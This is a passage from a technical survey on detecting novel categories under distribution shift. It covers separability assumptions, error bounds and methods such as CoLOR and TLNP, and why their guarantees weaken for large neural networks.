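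The usual assumption is separability, which requires that the new category never produce inputs that occur in the source data and that shifted known categories produce only inputs that do. With unlimited data, any input found only in the target must then belong to the new category. Wald and Saria relax separability to the "scarcity of unicorns", which requires that events rare among source inputs remain fairly rare among known inputs in the target. They measure violations as twice the largest difference between a detector's rejection rates on source inputs and on known target inputs, across all detectors that reject at most a share β of source inputs.

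Let r be the share of target data that a detector rejects, π the share of target data from the new category, and a_T the false-rejection rate on known target inputs. The detector's total error is π − r + 2(1 − π)a_T. The operator can measure r, and π is the same for every detector, but a_T is unknown. The quantity defined above matters because a_T can exceed the source false-rejection rate by at most half of it. For thresholds on the bell curve with the new camera, the quantity is 0.15 at β = 5% and 0.05 at β = 1%, so a stricter source budget also limits how much the shift can distort the result.

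Separability covers changes in the mix of familiar inputs, such as more urgent admissions. It doesn't cover a car in snow if the source data contain no snow, because the snowy car would count as new. SCONE handles that case with an energy margin and assumes instead that shifted inputs lie closer to ID data than outliers do.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to large image and text models and to several known classes. Their method, CoLOR, assumes separability. Earlier work showed that a weaker condition suffices when only the proportions of the known classes change. Roughly, each known class must include some inputs that occur in no other class, known or new. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this weaker condition is not enough when the inputs within each class can also shift, even if a perfect detector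 exists. They report that CoLOR significantly outperforms existing methods on CIFAR-100, Amazon reviews and the SUN397 collection of scenes, and that it still performs well when the new category is a small part of the target data, where other methods tend to do poorly.

### What carries over to deep networks

The theory requires candidate sets of limited complexity, and its sharper versions also require that averaging the scores of two candidates gives another candidate. Networks of a fixed design do not meet this second requirement. Kalan and colleagues propose allowing weighted averages of networks' scores, which does not increase the complexity measure they use, but the guarantee then applies to the ensemble rather than a single network. Their proof that the two-shift procedure runs in a reasonable time also assumes convex training losses, as with linear classifiers, while their experiments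 use small neural networks on tabular data.

TLNP also has a problem with large networks, because it filters networks by their errors on the same target outliers it trained them on. A network that can memorise 50 outliers will reject all of them, whatever weight the source data receives in training. Every network then passes the filter, and TLNP chooses among them using only the source data, so the filter no longer protects against an irrelevant source. Holding back some target outliers for the filter would avoid this but leave fewer for training.

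Chaudhari and colleagues similarly point out that CoNoC's finite-sample guarantees do not apply to models with far more parameters than the data can determine. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024), which adapts the approach to networks of linked items, also noted that CoNoC had succeeded only on tabular data. For large models, Chaudhari and colleagues prove an advantage over a standard classifier that separates source from target data, but only in a simplified setting with linear models and normal distributions.

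An engineer can stay closer to the theory by freezing a pretrained network and training only a linear detector on its features. This meets the main conditions on the candidate set if the loss is convex, the weights are bounded and the features were learned from separate data, although the margins remain wide. The labelled target outliers are harder to obtain. If the ID distribution has not shifted, wild data could replace them in the target constraint through the mixture identity, but this again takes many more samples when outliers are rare. If it has shifted, the operator also needs a fresh sample of target ID inputs, because the identity uses the false-rejection rate on target data.
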